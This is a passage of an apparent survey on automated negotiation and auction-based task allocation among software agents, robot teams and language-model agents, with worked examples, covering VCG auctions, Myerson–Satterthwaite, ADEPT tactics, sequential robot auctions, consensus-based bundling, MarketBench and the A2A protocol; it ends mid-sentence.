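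The manager could auction both parcels together and accept bids for each parcel and for the pair. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price rule to bundles, pays each winner

(lowest total cost without that winner) − (the other contractors' costs in the chosen allocation).

The van driver wins both parcels and receives €16, because the cyclist would deliver them for that amount without the van driver. Bidding honestly is again the best strategy. However, this is a combinatorial auction, and with twenty parcels each contractor may have to price more than a million bundles.

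### One buyer, one seller and private costs

The second-price rule makes contractors honest, but not managers. If the manager in TRACONET claimed that it would pay no more than €55, the cheaper centre would still accept, and the manager would pay €55 instead of €65. By doing this, the manager risks finding no centre that can make the delivery for €55. When there is only one contractor, there is no second bid, so the manager's stated maximum sets the price and the manager has an even stronger reason to understate it.

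Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can fully solve this problem. Let v be what the manager would save by handing over a task and c what the task would cost the contractor. Each side knows only its own figure. The two figures are independent, and each can lie anywhere within a range, where the two ranges overlap. If both sides care only about their average gain and act in their own interest, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

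- The task changes hands whenever v is greater than c.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside has to contribute money.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including repeated offers, lotteries and sealed bids. In a natural extension of the second-price rule, the manager pays the contractor's cost, c, and the contractor receives the task's value to the manager, v, so neither can improve its price by lying. But if v is €60 and c is €40, the manager pays €40, the contractor receives €60, and someone else has to supply the missing €20, which equals the whole gain from the deal.

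Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. Suppose v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €100. Both sides submit a sealed figure, and if the manager's offer is at least as high as the contractor's demand, they trade at the price halfway between. In one equilibrium, the manager, if able to trade profitably, offers 2v/3 + €8.33, and the contractor demands 2c/3 + €25. With v = €60 and c = €40, the offer is €48.33 and the demand is €51.67, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of €20.

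In this equilibrium they trade only when the gain is at least €25. This happens in 28% of cases, although a trade would be worthwhile in 50%. The missed trades are the less valuable ones, so the two sides still obtain 84% of the possible gain on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure without a subsidy does better for these ranges.

The theorem applies only if the ranges overlap. If the contractor's cost is never above €40 and the manager's saving is never below €50, they can always trade at €45. Competition also helps, because an agent with many rivals has less influence on the price. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's honest postmen do not contradict the theorem, since they share a known cost function, and a postman who hides a letter still has to deliver it.

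The theorem also matters for trading in a contract net, because Sandholm's proof of convergence assumes that agents carry out every deal that could benefit all its participants. When two agents have private costs and each tries to get a better price, they will sometimes miss such a deal, even if the rules allow it and they have unlimited time to negotiate.

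## Service agents that bargain over price, time and quality

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile deals must fail when costs are private, but they did not say how a program with a deadline should bargain. ADEPT, a British research project of the 1990s, needed practical rules for this. It built software agents that buy services from one another to carry out business processes, and its main example was the way BT prepares a quote for a customer who wants a network. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, describe the process as a chain of purchases:

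1. The sales agent buys a quote from the customer service agent. They bargain mainly over how soon it will be ready.
2. The customer service agent buys a credit check from one of several outside firms. They bargain over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. If the customer fails the check, the process ends.
3. If a standard product meets the customer's needs, the customer service agent issues a quote at once. Otherwise it buys a design from the design department, bargaining over time and quality.
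4. The design department buys legal advice. If plans of the customer's site are missing or out of date, it also buys a survey.

Buyers and sellers can both make counter-offers, unlike in RECONNET. BT's departments generally cooperate, while the credit-check firms compete for the work. Agents do not know each other's priorities, deadlines or price limits, so they cannot tell in advance whether a deal is possible.

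### How an agent answers an offer

*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) presented and tested a set of bargaining rules for such agents. An agent first scores an offer with a weighted sum, as RECONNET's buyers do.

The agent then works out the counter-offer it would make next. If the offer it has received scores at least as high, it accepts. Otherwise it sends the counter-offer, or ends the negotiation if its deadline has passed. An agent may accept a price it refused earlier, because its own demands have since fallen.

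### Conceding as the deadline approaches

Faratin and colleagues call a rule for choosing the next counter-offer a tactic. A time-dependent tactic looks only at the clock. If an agent's acceptable prices run from min to max, its offer at time t is

- min + α(t) · (max − min) for a buyer, and
- max − α(t) · (max − min) for a seller.

The function α(t) measures how far the agent has moved towards its limit:

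α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) · (t / t_max)^(1/β).

Here κ sets the opening offer, t_max is the agent's deadline and β sets how fast the agent concedes. With β = 1 it concedes steadily. With β below 1 it holds out until shortly before the deadline, a tactic called Boulware after a General Electric executive famous for take-it-or-leave-it offers. With β above 1 it makes most of its concessions early and is called a conceder. In an exponential version, α(t) = κ^((1 − t/t_max)^β), a Boulware agent holds out even longer.

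Suppose the customer service agent will pay £20 to £60 for a credit check, and a firm will do one for £40 to £80. Any price between £40 and £60 would suit both. They take turns making offers, each starting with its best price (κ = 0), and the buyer concedes steadily. The table shows three versions of the negotiation, all with the seller's deadline at time 10.

| Time | Who moves | Steady seller (β = 1) | Stubborn seller (β = 0.2) | Stubborn seller, buyer's deadline at time 6 |
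|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| 1 | Seller | £76 | £80.00 | £80.00 |
| 2 | Buyer | £28 | £28 | £33.33 |
| 3 | Seller | £68 | £79.90 | £79.90 |
| 4 | Buyer | £36 | £36 | £46.67 |
| 5 | Seller | £60 | £78.75 | £78.75 |
| 6 | Buyer | £44 | £44 | £60 |
| 7 | Seller | £52 | £73.28 | Still wants £73.28, no deal |
| 8 | Buyer | Accepts £52 | £52 | |
| 9 | Seller | | £56.38 | |
| 10 | Buyer | | Accepts £56.38 | |

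The seller earns an extra £4.38 by being stubborn when both agents have until time 10. When the buyer has to finish by time 6, an equally stubborn seller loses the contract. The buyer offers its limit of £60, £20 more than the seller's minimum, but the seller does not know that this is the last offer.

Sierra and colleagues prove that two agents with time-dependent tactics always agree on a price if their ranges overlap and their deadlines are the same. At the deadline the buyer will pay its maximum and the seller will accept its minimum, so their positions must have crossed. The proof compares both positions at the deadline, so agents that take turns and break off after it can still fail to agree if one makes its only real concession at the last moment and the other has no time to answer.

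### Watching rivals and copying the opponent

A resource-dependent tactic replaces the clock with something else that may run out, such as money or willing sellers. The agent's position is then

α = κ + (1 − κ) · e^(−r),

where r measures how much of the resource is left. If r is the number of sellers still negotiating, the buyer in the example offers £22 while it has three sellers to choose from and about £35 when only one remains. Another version sets r = μN²/L, where N is the number of opponents, L is the total number of messages exchanged with them and μ represents the agent's patience. With one opponent and μ = 1, the agent has moved 37% of the way to its limit after one message and 90% after ten.

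Imitative tactics copy the opponent's concessions. Suppose the seller cuts its price from £80 to £72 and the buyer's last offer was £36. A buyer that copies the change in pounds raises its offer by £8 to £44, perhaps with a small random adjustment. A buyer that copies the change in proportion multiplies its offer by 80/72, which raises it to £40. A third variant averages the opponent's changes over several rounds.

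Proportional imitation favours the buyer, because the same percentage is worth less on a lower figure. When the buyer imitates the seller, the outcome is also predictable, because the product of the seller's price and the buyer's reply stays constant. A seller that opens at £80 and gets a reply of £30 will meet the buyer at √(80 × 30), or about £49. A reply below £20 would put the meeting point below the seller's minimum of £40, so they would never agree. (Sierra and colleagues print this condition with the inequality reversed.) Two imitators can negotiate forever if neither has a deadline, since each may be waiting for the other to move.

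An agent can also mix tactics by averaging the offers they produce. If a time-based tactic gives £44 and imitation gives £40, a buyer that gives the time-based tactic three times the weight offers £43. The weights can change during the negotiation, so that the buyer imitates at first and uses the time-based tactic as its deadline approaches.

### Which tactics won

Faratin and colleagues compared nine tactics, three from each family, in negotiations over price alone. In each experiment, every tactic played every other in 200 random settings. The price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was always possible, but each agent had its own deadline.

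Agents that conceded at a roughly steady pace had the highest average score, counting a failed negotiation as zero. Imitators came next, then stubborn ("Boulware") agents, and quick conceders came last. Boulware agents had been expected to do best when deadlines were long. They got the best prices when they reached a deal, but they reached significantly fewer deals than any other family of agents.

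With short deadlines, most tactics produced far fewer deals. Only the conceders reached deals about as often as before, and they now scored higher than the Boulware agents. The resource-dependent agents with a high μ also did badly, because they conceded according to the number of messages, regardless of the time left. Steady concession was still the best choice, and imitation again did fairly well.

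Boulware agents exchanged the most messages and conceders the fewest. With a tax on every message, conceders did better than Boulware agents even when deadlines were long. The opening offer involved a similar trade-off. Sellers that opened near their maximum earned more but needed many more rounds, while sellers that opened low often had their first offer accepted.

The first runs also showed how the design of such experiments can skew their results, because buyers scored higher than sellers with every tactic. This was partly because of proportional imitation and partly because the buyer always made the first offer. Time had passed before a fast-conceding seller made its opening offer, so that offer already gave up most of the seller's range. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the imitators and chose at random which side made the first offer.

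The ranking also depends on the opponents. Each tactic met an equal mix of all nine tactics, including conceders that gave almost everything away. Faratin and colleagues expected quite different results in a population of only Boulware agents, but they did not test such a population.

### Giving way on the issue that matters less

When two agents bargain over price alone, every pound one gains costs the other a pound. They can both do better by bargaining over several issues, provided that they care about different things. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings explain in *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs* that this mattered in the BT application because some of the agents belonged to the same organisation and had reason to care about each other's results.

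Suppose the design department wants a site survey. The price can range from £100 to £200, and the survey can take up to ten days. The department gives time a weight of 0.75 and price a weight of 0.25. The surveyors, who want as many days as possible, give time 0.25 and price 0.75.

| Offer | Design department's score | Surveyors' score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150, 5 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
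| £180, 4 days | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| £200, immediately | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The department can move from the first offer to the second without lowering its score. It pays £30 more, which matters little to it, and getting the survey a day earlier makes up for the difference. The surveyors' score rises by 0.20. If both sides keep making such trades, they can reach the last offer, where each gets everything it wants on the issue it values most. Agents using the concession tactics would not find these trades, because the tactics treat each issue separately and can only lower an agent's own score.

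The department would have to guess that the surveyors care more about price. *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) describes an agent that doesn't build a detailed model of its opponent. From the offers that are equally good for itself, the agent picks the one most similar to the opponent's last offer, which the opponent presumably likes.

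In their example, a car dealer offers a green car for £27,000 with delivery in ten weeks. The customer asks for a yellow one for £21,000 immediately. The dealer generates three new offers that are worth exactly as much to it as the first:

| New offer | Similarity to the customer's request |
|---|---|
| Yellow, £28,132, 5 weeks | 0.839 |
| Red, £26,568, 12 weeks | 0.828 |
| Violet, £28,506, 7 weeks | 0.751 |

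The dealer offers the yellow car, based on a calculation that gives price 80% of the weight. If the dealer thought the customer gave price 90% of the weight and split the rest equally, it would offer the red car instead. The method therefore still relies on a guess about the customer's priorities.

The full method starts from the opponent's last offer and searches in small steps. At each step it creates random variations that are slightly better for the agent and keeps the one most similar to the opponent's offer. It stops when the offer is as good for the agent as its own previous one. In tests with four issues, generating 100 variations at each of 40 steps usually produced an offer that was better for the opponent, while generating only five usually did not. Knowing the order of the opponent's priorities helped about as much as knowing the exact weights. Wrong weights gave worse results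 than equal weights, so an agent with no information about the opponent's priorities should weight the issues equally.

Faratin and colleagues also ran whole negotiations with a limit of twenty offers. A "smart" agent made trade-offs and lowered its own target slightly whenever the two sides stopped getting closer. A "serial" agent alternated between trade-offs and plain concessions, and a "responsive" agent only conceded.

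| Pair | Sum of final scores | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Smart and smart | Highest of all pairs | 19 |
| Smart and serial | 1.27 | 14 |
| Serial and serial | 1.18 | 13 |
| Serial and responsive | 1.08 | 12 |

Splitting every issue evenly would have given a total of 1.00, and the best possible total for the weights they used is 1.60. Trade-offs therefore captured a good part of the available gain, but they required more messages. Each result comes from a single case, so small differences between the pairs mean little. Two smart agents also finished only just before the limit, and with a tighter one they might not have reached a deal.

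Agents that settle one issue at a time lose some of these opportunities. Scafeş and Bădică, in *Complex negotiations in multi-agent systems*, report that Shaheen Fatima and colleagues compared bargaining over all issues as a package, over each issue separately but at the same time, and over one issue after another. Bargaining over the package was the best of the three, with both complete and incomplete information.

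### Why fully informed agents would not haggle

The ADEPT agents exchange many offers because they know little about each other. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining between two parties who know everything about each other. They take turns proposing how to divide a gain, with no deadline, but each round of delay multiplies the gain's value to both of them by a factor δ, which is less than 1.

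Suppose the proposer always keeps a share s. The responder can refuse and become the proposer in the next round, which is worth δs today. The proposer therefore has to offer δs and no more, so 1 − s = δs and

s = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder accepts at once because it would gain nothing by waiting. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) notes that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium that holds at every stage of the game.

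In the credit-check example, the gain to divide is £20. If δ is 0.9 and the buyer proposes first, it keeps £10.53 and offers a price of £49.47. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the two sides split the gain evenly. If they differ in patience, the more patient one does better. A buyer with discount factor δ_b that goes first against a seller with δ_s keeps a share of (1 − δ_s)/(1 − δ_b·δ_s). If the buyer's factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.5, the buyer keeps £18.18 and offers £41.82.

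This prediction fails if the buyer cannot tell which kind of seller it faces. An impatient seller would accept less than £49.47, but a patient seller would refuse £41.82, which would delay agreement by a round. An impatient seller also has a reason to refuse, because the buyer may then believe it is patient. Rubinstein analysed this kind of bargaining in 1985, where one player does not know how patient the other is.

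Private deadlines can delay agreement much further. Scafeş and Bădică cite a 1999 result by Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan that rational agents in this situation wait until the earlier of the two deadlines. An agent that made an acceptable offer before then would suggest that its own deadline was near, and the other side would hold out for more. When the first deadline arrives, the agent facing it gives up the entire gain. In the credit-check example, the buyer with the early deadline made such an offer, but the seller was following a fixed concession curve and turned it down.

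Faratin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their tactics are the best replies to one another, as a game theorist would want. They consider Rubinstein's assumptions unrealistic for agents that have limited computing time and many issues to settle. Experiments must therefore show whether the tactics are useful.

### A competition for negotiating agents

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has provided such experiments since 2010. In its early years, two agents at a time exchanged offers on several issues for up to three minutes. Each knew only its own preferences, and both scored zero if they ran out of time. Every agent negotiated with all the others in a range of scenarios, and the one with the highest average score won.

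The 2011 winner, HardHeaded, came from Delft University of Technology. It combined a Boulware tactic, conceding very slowly until late in the session, with trade-offs. Among offers that were about equally good for itself, it chose the one it estimated to be best for the opponent. It inferred the opponent's priorities from which demands stayed the same from one offer to the next.

The success of a stubborn agent seems to contradict the 1998 experiments, in which steady concession did best. The results probably differ because both agents in the competition shared a known deadline and had time for many offers. The opponent was therefore less likely to leave before the stubborn agent conceded.

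Competitors can also learn from one another's designs. *The 4th International Workshop on Agent-based Complex Automated Negotiations* (ACAN2011) included a session where the finalists described their agents. Albayaydh and Zhao modelled their 2026 benchmark on the competition, but used language models instead of hand-written strategies.

In 2019 the competition added a supply-chain league, in which each agent runs a simulated factory. The agent buys materials from agents one step up the chain and sells products to agents one step down, and its score is its profit. It bargains with several partners at once over quantity, price and delivery date, so the value of one contract depends on the others, as it did for TRACONET's trucking centres.

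Suppose a factory has promised goods that require 10 units of material. It asks four suppliers for 5 units each, estimating that each has a 50% chance of agreeing. On average it will get 10 units, but it has only a 37.5% chance of getting exactly that number. It has a 31% chance of getting too little and failing its customers, and the same chance of paying for material it does not need. The factory can improve these odds by changing its remaining offers as each contract closes. If the first two suppliers agree, it should stop bargaining with the other two, even if they are about to offer a better price.

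## Robot teams that bid for places to visit

The factories in the supply-chain league bargain because they have different owners. The robots in a team usually have the same owner, who can program them to bid honestly, so they don't need to bargain or guard against false bids. But each robot has information that the others lack, for example about its position, its battery level or a blocked door it has just found. Its bid reduces this information to one number, which the team can compare with other bids.

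### A contract net on wheels

*Sold!* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2002) describes MURDOCH, a variant of the contract net that was run on a group of wheeled robots. A manager addresses each task announcement by the equipment the task needs, such as wheels and a camera, rather than by robot name, and only free robots with that equipment receive it. Each of these robots calculates a fitness score, such as its distance from the goal, and the manager closes the auction after 1.5 seconds.

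The winning robot gets a contract for a limited time. The manager renews it as long as the robot replies and makes progress, and otherwise gives the task to another robot. This handles the loss of a contractor after the award, which none of the five protocols in the Australian military simulation could do.

Gerkey and Matarić tested the renewals by having two robots push a box too large for them to see past. A third robot tracked the box's angle with a laser and auctioned two tasks, pushing on the left and pushing on the right, each lasting three seconds. In one set of trials, the researchers shut down one pusher after the box had moved about 0.6 metres. The other robot then pushed the two ends in turn. When they switched the first robot back on, it rejoined the team and the two finished the job together. In another set of trials, they cut the power to a robot's motors but left its radio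 on, so it kept bidding for work it could not do. The third robot had to detect the lack of progress and exclude the disabled robot.

MURDOCH gives each task to the most suitable free robot, without regard to later tasks. That is reasonable when tasks arrive at random, as they did in a three-hour test with eight machines. A team with a full list of places to visit can plan further ahead.

### One place per round

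The simplest way to divide such a list is to auction all the places at once, with each robot bidding its distance to each place. *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) shows that these parallel auctions can make robots travel much farther than necessary. Suppose ten robots stand in a row, one metre apart, and ten places lie in a parallel row 100 metres away. Every robot wins the place opposite, and together they travel 1,000 metres, but one robot could visit all ten places in 109 metres. The ratio between the two distances has no upper limit, because it grows with the number of robots and the distance between the rows.

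A combinatorial auction would avoid this, but fifty places form more than 10^15 possible bundles. Koenig and colleagues recommend a compromise, the sequential single-item auction:

1. For every place still available, each robot works out how much that place would lengthen its shortest route through the places it has already won. This is a marginal cost, as in TRACONET.
2. Each robot sends only its lowest bid.
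3. The lowest bid of all wins. Every robot hears the bids and can identify the winner, so the team needs no auctioneer.
4. The robots repeat these steps until no places are left.

In the example with the two rows, the robot that wins the first place must travel 100 metres to reach it. The next place adds only one metre to that robot's route, so the same robot wins all ten. A robot has to send a new bid only when the place it last bid for has been taken. Ten robots with fifty places therefore send at most 500 bids. If a robot later finds a wall across its route, the team auctions the unvisited places again.

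Working out the bids can still be slow, because each one requires finding paths around obstacles. Kishimoto and Sturtevant (2008) tested five robots with fifty places to visit in *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing*. Planning took more than 40 times as long on a map of 600 × 600 squares as on one of 100 × 100. When the robots estimated distances on a coarser version of a large map, planning was about a hundred times faster and the routes were only a few per cent longer.

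### Where the lowest bid leads astray

Suppose robots A and B stand on a straight track, A at 0 metres and B at 21. Between them, they have to visit places 1 and 2, at 10 and 12 metres, and places 3 and 4, at 31 and 33 metres. They do not have to return.

| Round | A's lowest bid (m) | B's lowest bid (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, for place 1 | 9, for place 2 | B wins place 2 |
| 2 | 10, for place 1 | 2, for place 1 | B wins place 1 |
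| 3 | 31, for place 3 | 20, for place 3 | B wins place 3 |
| 4 | 33, for place 4 | 3, for place 4 | B wins place 4 |

Robot B visits all four places and travels 34 metres, 11 to the left and then 23 to the right, while A stands still. In the best plan, A visits places 1 and 2, B visits places 3 and 4, and each travels 12 metres. The total distance under the auction is therefore 42% longer than the best plan's 24 metres.

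The mistake happens in the first round. B is slightly closer to place 2 than A is to either of its nearest places, but going left takes B away from places 3 and 4, which only B can reach without travelling far. B's bid of 9 metres leaves out the extra distance this adds later because B has not yet won any places on the right. The award is final, so the team cannot correct it when the extra distance appears in round 3.

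The robots could repair the plan by trading afterwards, but only with a cluster deal. If B hands over places 1 and 2 together, B saves 22 metres and A travels 12. If B hands over only place 1, B saves 4 metres and A travels 10. Handing over only place 2 saves B nothing.

*Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) changes the order of the awards instead. In each round, the team awards the place with the largest gap between the best and second-best bids, because giving that place to the wrong robot would add the most travel. On the track, the gap in the first round is 1 metre for place 1, 3 metres for place 2, and 21 metres for each of places 3 and 4, so B wins places 3 and 4 first. Going back for place 1 would then add 22 metres to B's route, compared with 10 for A, so A wins place 1 and then place 2, which gives the team the best plan.

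### Why the total is never more than twice the best

Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005), in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, proved that the sequential auction never leads to more than twice the shortest possible total distance. The proof assumes that the robots know the terrain, that every path is equally long for all robots and in both directions, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Finding each robot's shortest route is NP-hard, but the bound still holds if each robot inserts a new place wherever it lengthens the existing route least.

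The idea is to compare the winning bids with the shortest network of links that connects every place to a robot, directly or through other places.

1. The routes in the best plan form such a network themselves, so the best plan cannot be shorter than the cheapest network. On the track, the network consists of the links from B to place 2, from place 2 to place 1, from B to place 3, and from place 3 to place 4. Its length is 9 + 2 + 10 + 2 = 23 metres, and the best plan takes 24.
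2. In each round, let e be the length of the shortest link between a place nobody has won yet and either a robot's starting point or a place already won. The robot at the near end could travel out along this link and back again, which would add at most 2e to its route. The winning bid is therefore at most 2e.
3. Added up over all rounds, the values of e come to no more than the length of the cheapest network.
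4. The total distance is therefore at most twice the length of the network, and so at most twice that of the best plan.

In the example, the limits on the four winning bids are 18, 4, 20 and 4 metres, and the actual bids are 9, 2, 20 and 3. The third bid equals its limit because B has to travel 10 metres back as well as the 10 metres between its starting point and place 3.

The third step requires showing that the sum of the values of e cannot exceed the length of the shortest network. Prim's algorithm, a standard method, builds that network by always adding the shortest link to an unconnected place, but the auction may award the places in a different order. Koenig and colleagues therefore imagine shortening the link to each newly won place to e, so that Prim's algorithm would follow the auction's order. The resulting network's length is the sum of the values of e, and it cannot exceed the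 original length because shortening links never makes the shortest network longer.

The factor of two also appears in the travelling salesman problem, where a classic method builds a route by going twice along every link of the shortest network that connects the places, skipping those already visited. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) presents an algorithm that first auctions the places and then uses this method to turn each robot's share into a route.

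Koenig and colleagues also give a case with two robots and two places in which the auction's total is 1.5 times the best, so the worst case is between 1.5 and 2 times the best. Typical results are much better. *Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006*, by Dias, Jones and colleagues (2006), gives an example in which the total distance is 271 with the best plan, 280 with the sequential auction and 427 with parallel auctions.

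### When the longest route matters more

If the team has to finish quickly, as in clearing mines, the length of the longest route matters more than the total, and the auction's guarantee is much weaker. With n robots, its longest route is at most 2n times the best possible, or 20 times for ten robots. This is because the longest route cannot exceed the total distance, which is at most twice the best total, and the best total is at most n times the longest route in the fastest plan. On the track, the auction's longest route was 34 metres instead of 12, although the total was only 42% too long.

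Each robot can bid the length of its whole route including the new place, instead of just the extra distance, so that a robot with a long route is less likely to win more places. In search and rescue, where the average time until a robot reaches each place matters most, each robot can bid the increase in the sum of its arrival times. The tutorial compares these three bidding rules for two robots and ten places.

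| What the robots bid | Total distance | Longest route | Average arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra distance | 193.5 | 168.5 | 79.2 |
| Length of the whole route | 219.2 | 125.8 | 61.4 |
| Increase in the sum of arrival times | 219.2 | 128.5 | 59.1 |
| Best possible for each measure | 189.2 | 109.3 | 55.5 |

Each rule does best on the measure it is meant for. When robots bid the extra distance, the total distance is only 2% above the best, but the longest route is 54% above the best. Bidding the whole route instead cuts the excess for the longest route to 15% and raises the excess for the total to 16%. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, a survey, reports that the bound for the longest route still grows in proportion to the number of robots under this rule.

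Central planners often have the same bias towards total distance. According to *HEHA* (2025), which presents a planner for teams of different robots exploring unknown terrain, most routing algorithms minimise the total and can leave one robot with a very long route. Many exploration systems use public solvers such as Google OR-Tools, some of which can be set to shorten the longest route indirectly. But when certain places are open only to certain robots, these solvers are usually slow, or return plans that are poor or break those restrictions. A central solver therefore may not beat an auction on a moving team, although this criticism applies to general-purpose software and is not based on a direct comparison with auctions.

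### Bundles without an auctioneer

The sequential auction requires every robot to receive every bid in every round, but drones spread over a large area may be able to communicate only with the few nearest them. In *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009), Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How designed the consensus-based bundle algorithm for such teams. Each place has a value, and the team tries to maximize the total it collects. The drones alternate between two phases.

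In the first phase, each drone builds a bundle by itself. It calculates how much each place would add to the value of its current route, and considers only places where this amount is higher than any bid it knows of. It adds the place with the highest amount, records that amount as its bid, and repeats the process until its bundle is full or no place qualifies.

In the second phase, each drone tells its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each place, which drone made that bid, and the time of its latest information about each drone. Drones use these times to discard outdated reports. A drone that learns of a higher bid for a place in its bundle gives up that place and every place it added afterwards, because it calculated its bids for the later places on the assumption that it would also visit the lost one. Then the first phase begins again.

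Suppose drones X, Y and Z form a chain, so X and Z can communicate only through Y. X has bid 8 for site 1 and then 5 for site 2, and Z has bid 10 for site 1. After one exchange of messages, Y has both bids for site 1 and records Z as the highest bidder. After the second exchange, X receives this record and drops both sites. It can reach site 2 sooner without the trip to site 1, so it now bids 6 for site 2.

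The algorithm is guaranteed to converge if the drones can all reach one another through some chain of neighbours and their values show diminishing returns, meaning that a place never becomes worth more to a drone because it has added other places to its bundle. With diminishing returns, no drone can later beat the highest bid in the team, so that award is settled once messages have carried the bid to every drone. The same then holds for the highest remaining bid, and so on. The drones therefore reach the same allocation as a sequential auction by highest value. With m places and at most D steps between any two drones, this takes at most m × D rounds of messages, or at most 80 rounds for twenty places and four steps.

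Convergence here means that no two drones claim the same place. The drones compare only bids, so they can converge without agreeing on the facts. If one drone's map is wrong, the team still settles on an allocation without conflicts, though perhaps a poor one.

When the information is accurate, no value is negative and returns diminish, the result is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. Suppose X and Y can each visit one site. Site 1 is worth 10 to X and 9 to Y, while site 2 is worth 9 to X and nothing to Y. X outbids Y for site 1, so the team collects 10, when sending X to site 2 and Y to site 1 would have collected 18. X's award rules out only two awards in the best plan, the one that uses X and the one that covers site 1. Both were available when X won, so neither was worth more than 10, and the best plan could not have collected more than 20.

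The condition of diminishing returns is restrictive when the goal is to save distance. On the track, visiting place 1 would at first have added 11 metres to robot B's route, but only 2 metres once B had won place 2, so place 1 became more attractive. When bids can rise in this way, drones may keep outbidding each other indefinitely. Luke Johnson, Choi and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2012, in which a drone never bids more for a new place than it bid for those already in its bundle. This restores convergence but not the 50% guarantee. The factor of two for total distance does not depend on diminishing returns, because its proof relies on the geometry of the routes and allows winning one place to reduce the extra distance to others nearby.

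### Three robots in an office

These guarantees concern planned routes, but real robots also have to avoid each other in corridors. In *Evaluating auction-based task allocation in multi-robot teams*, Schneider, Balas and colleagues simulated three robots that had to visit eight places in an office-like area, and measured what happened after the auction. They compared parallel and sequential auctions with two simpler methods. In round-robin allocation, the robots take places in turn without bidding. In an ordered auction, they bid for one place at a time in a fixed order. The table gives averages over ten runs for one set of places.

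| Method | Starting together: distance (m) | Starting together: time (s) | Starting apart: distance (m) | Starting apart: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 35.4 | 478 | 44.7 | 605 |
| Ordered auction | 31.3 | 421 | 21.1 | 300 |
| Sequential auction | 28.7 | 435 | 17.7 | 229 |
| Parallel auction | 32.3 | 1,056 | 25.6 | 381 |

The sequential auction gave the shortest distance from both starting positions. It took the longest to run, but only about a second. When the robots started together, the parallel auction gave every place to the same robot and left the other two idle, so the team needed more than twice as long as with any other method. The simulated robots visited places in the order they won them, even if another order was shorter, so these distances could have been lower.

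Three of these researchers, Schneider, Sklar and Parsons, from King's College London and the University of Liverpool, then tested the same four methods under harder conditions and on real robots. *Evaluating Multi-Robot Teamwork in Parameterised Environments* reports 192 trials with three physical robots and 960 in simulation. New tasks now appeared while the robots were moving. Some tasks needed two robots at once, as when moving a heavy object, and some could start only after another was finished, as when debris blocks a doorway.

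No method was best in every environment. When the physical robots started together and each task needed only one of them, the parallel auction gave significantly shorter distances than the other three methods, including the sequential auction, which had done best in the earlier simulation. When the robots started apart, the three auctions gave much more similar distances, and round-robin's were much longer. With two-robot tasks, the ranking was hard to predict, and round-robin was not always the worst.

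This result is partly due to conditions that the proofs don't cover. The factor of two applies when the team has the full list of places from the start and each place needs one robot. It does not cover the time a robot spends waiting for a partner, which is not included in bids based on distance.

The evidence from physical robots is also limited for some measures, because each method was tested only three times in each condition. For tasks that needed two robots, the time physical robots took to carry them out differed significantly between methods in only two of the eight conditions. In simulation, with fifteen trials of each method in each condition, it differed significantly in all eight.

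## Language-model agents that bid for tasks

A robot can calculate its bid from a map, but an agent built on a language model usually has to guess, because it cannot measure in advance how hard a question is or how many tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) the answer will take. In versions of the contract net that developers have adapted for such agents, each agent publishes a description of its skills, receives a task in ordinary language, and replies with an estimate of cost, time and confidence. Smith's bids did not include confidence because a sensor node either had a sensor or did not, whereas a language model can fail at a task well within its advertised skills.

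Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, built a test market of this kind for software repairs. Each agent bids a price, a completion time and its probability p of success. The operator pays for the computing and awards the task to the bid with the highest value of

p · (value of the task − price) − (1 − p) · penalty for failure − computing cost,

using the completion time only to break ties. Suppose a task is worth 90 credits, the penalty is 20 and computing costs 5. Agent X asks for 30 credits and gives its chance of success as 90%, which scores 47. Agent Y asks for 20 and gives 70%, which scores 38, so X wins. If X's real chance is 60%, its bid was worth only 23 and the task should have gone to Y.

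### What Agent2Agent supplies

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 so that agents from different developers could work together. The table follows the description in *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | What A2A supplies | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding contractors | An "Agent Card", a file listing an agent's skills, address and login requirements | A way to check the listed skills |
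| Announcing and bidding | Messages between two agents | Whom to ask, and what a bid contains |
| Awarding | A request that starts the task | The rule for choosing a contractor |
| Working | Task states: submitted, working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled | Budgets and deadlines |
| Reporting | A standard format for results | Checks on quality, and payment |

A manager that reads the cards, picks one agent and sends it the task is using something close to Smith's directed contract. A developer who wants an auction has to build it on top of the protocol.

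Albayaydh and Zhao propose a formal A2A extension for sealed bids. Each bid names the task and the bidder, and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the offer that would expose any later change. Only the auctioneer may receive the bids, and it then calculates payments by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. The extension would standardise the auction, but the agents would still have to work out what to bid.

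### Doing a task or paying for it

COALESCE is a system for deciding whether an agent should do a task itself or outsource it. It does not ask for competing bids, but compares the terms that contractors advertise:

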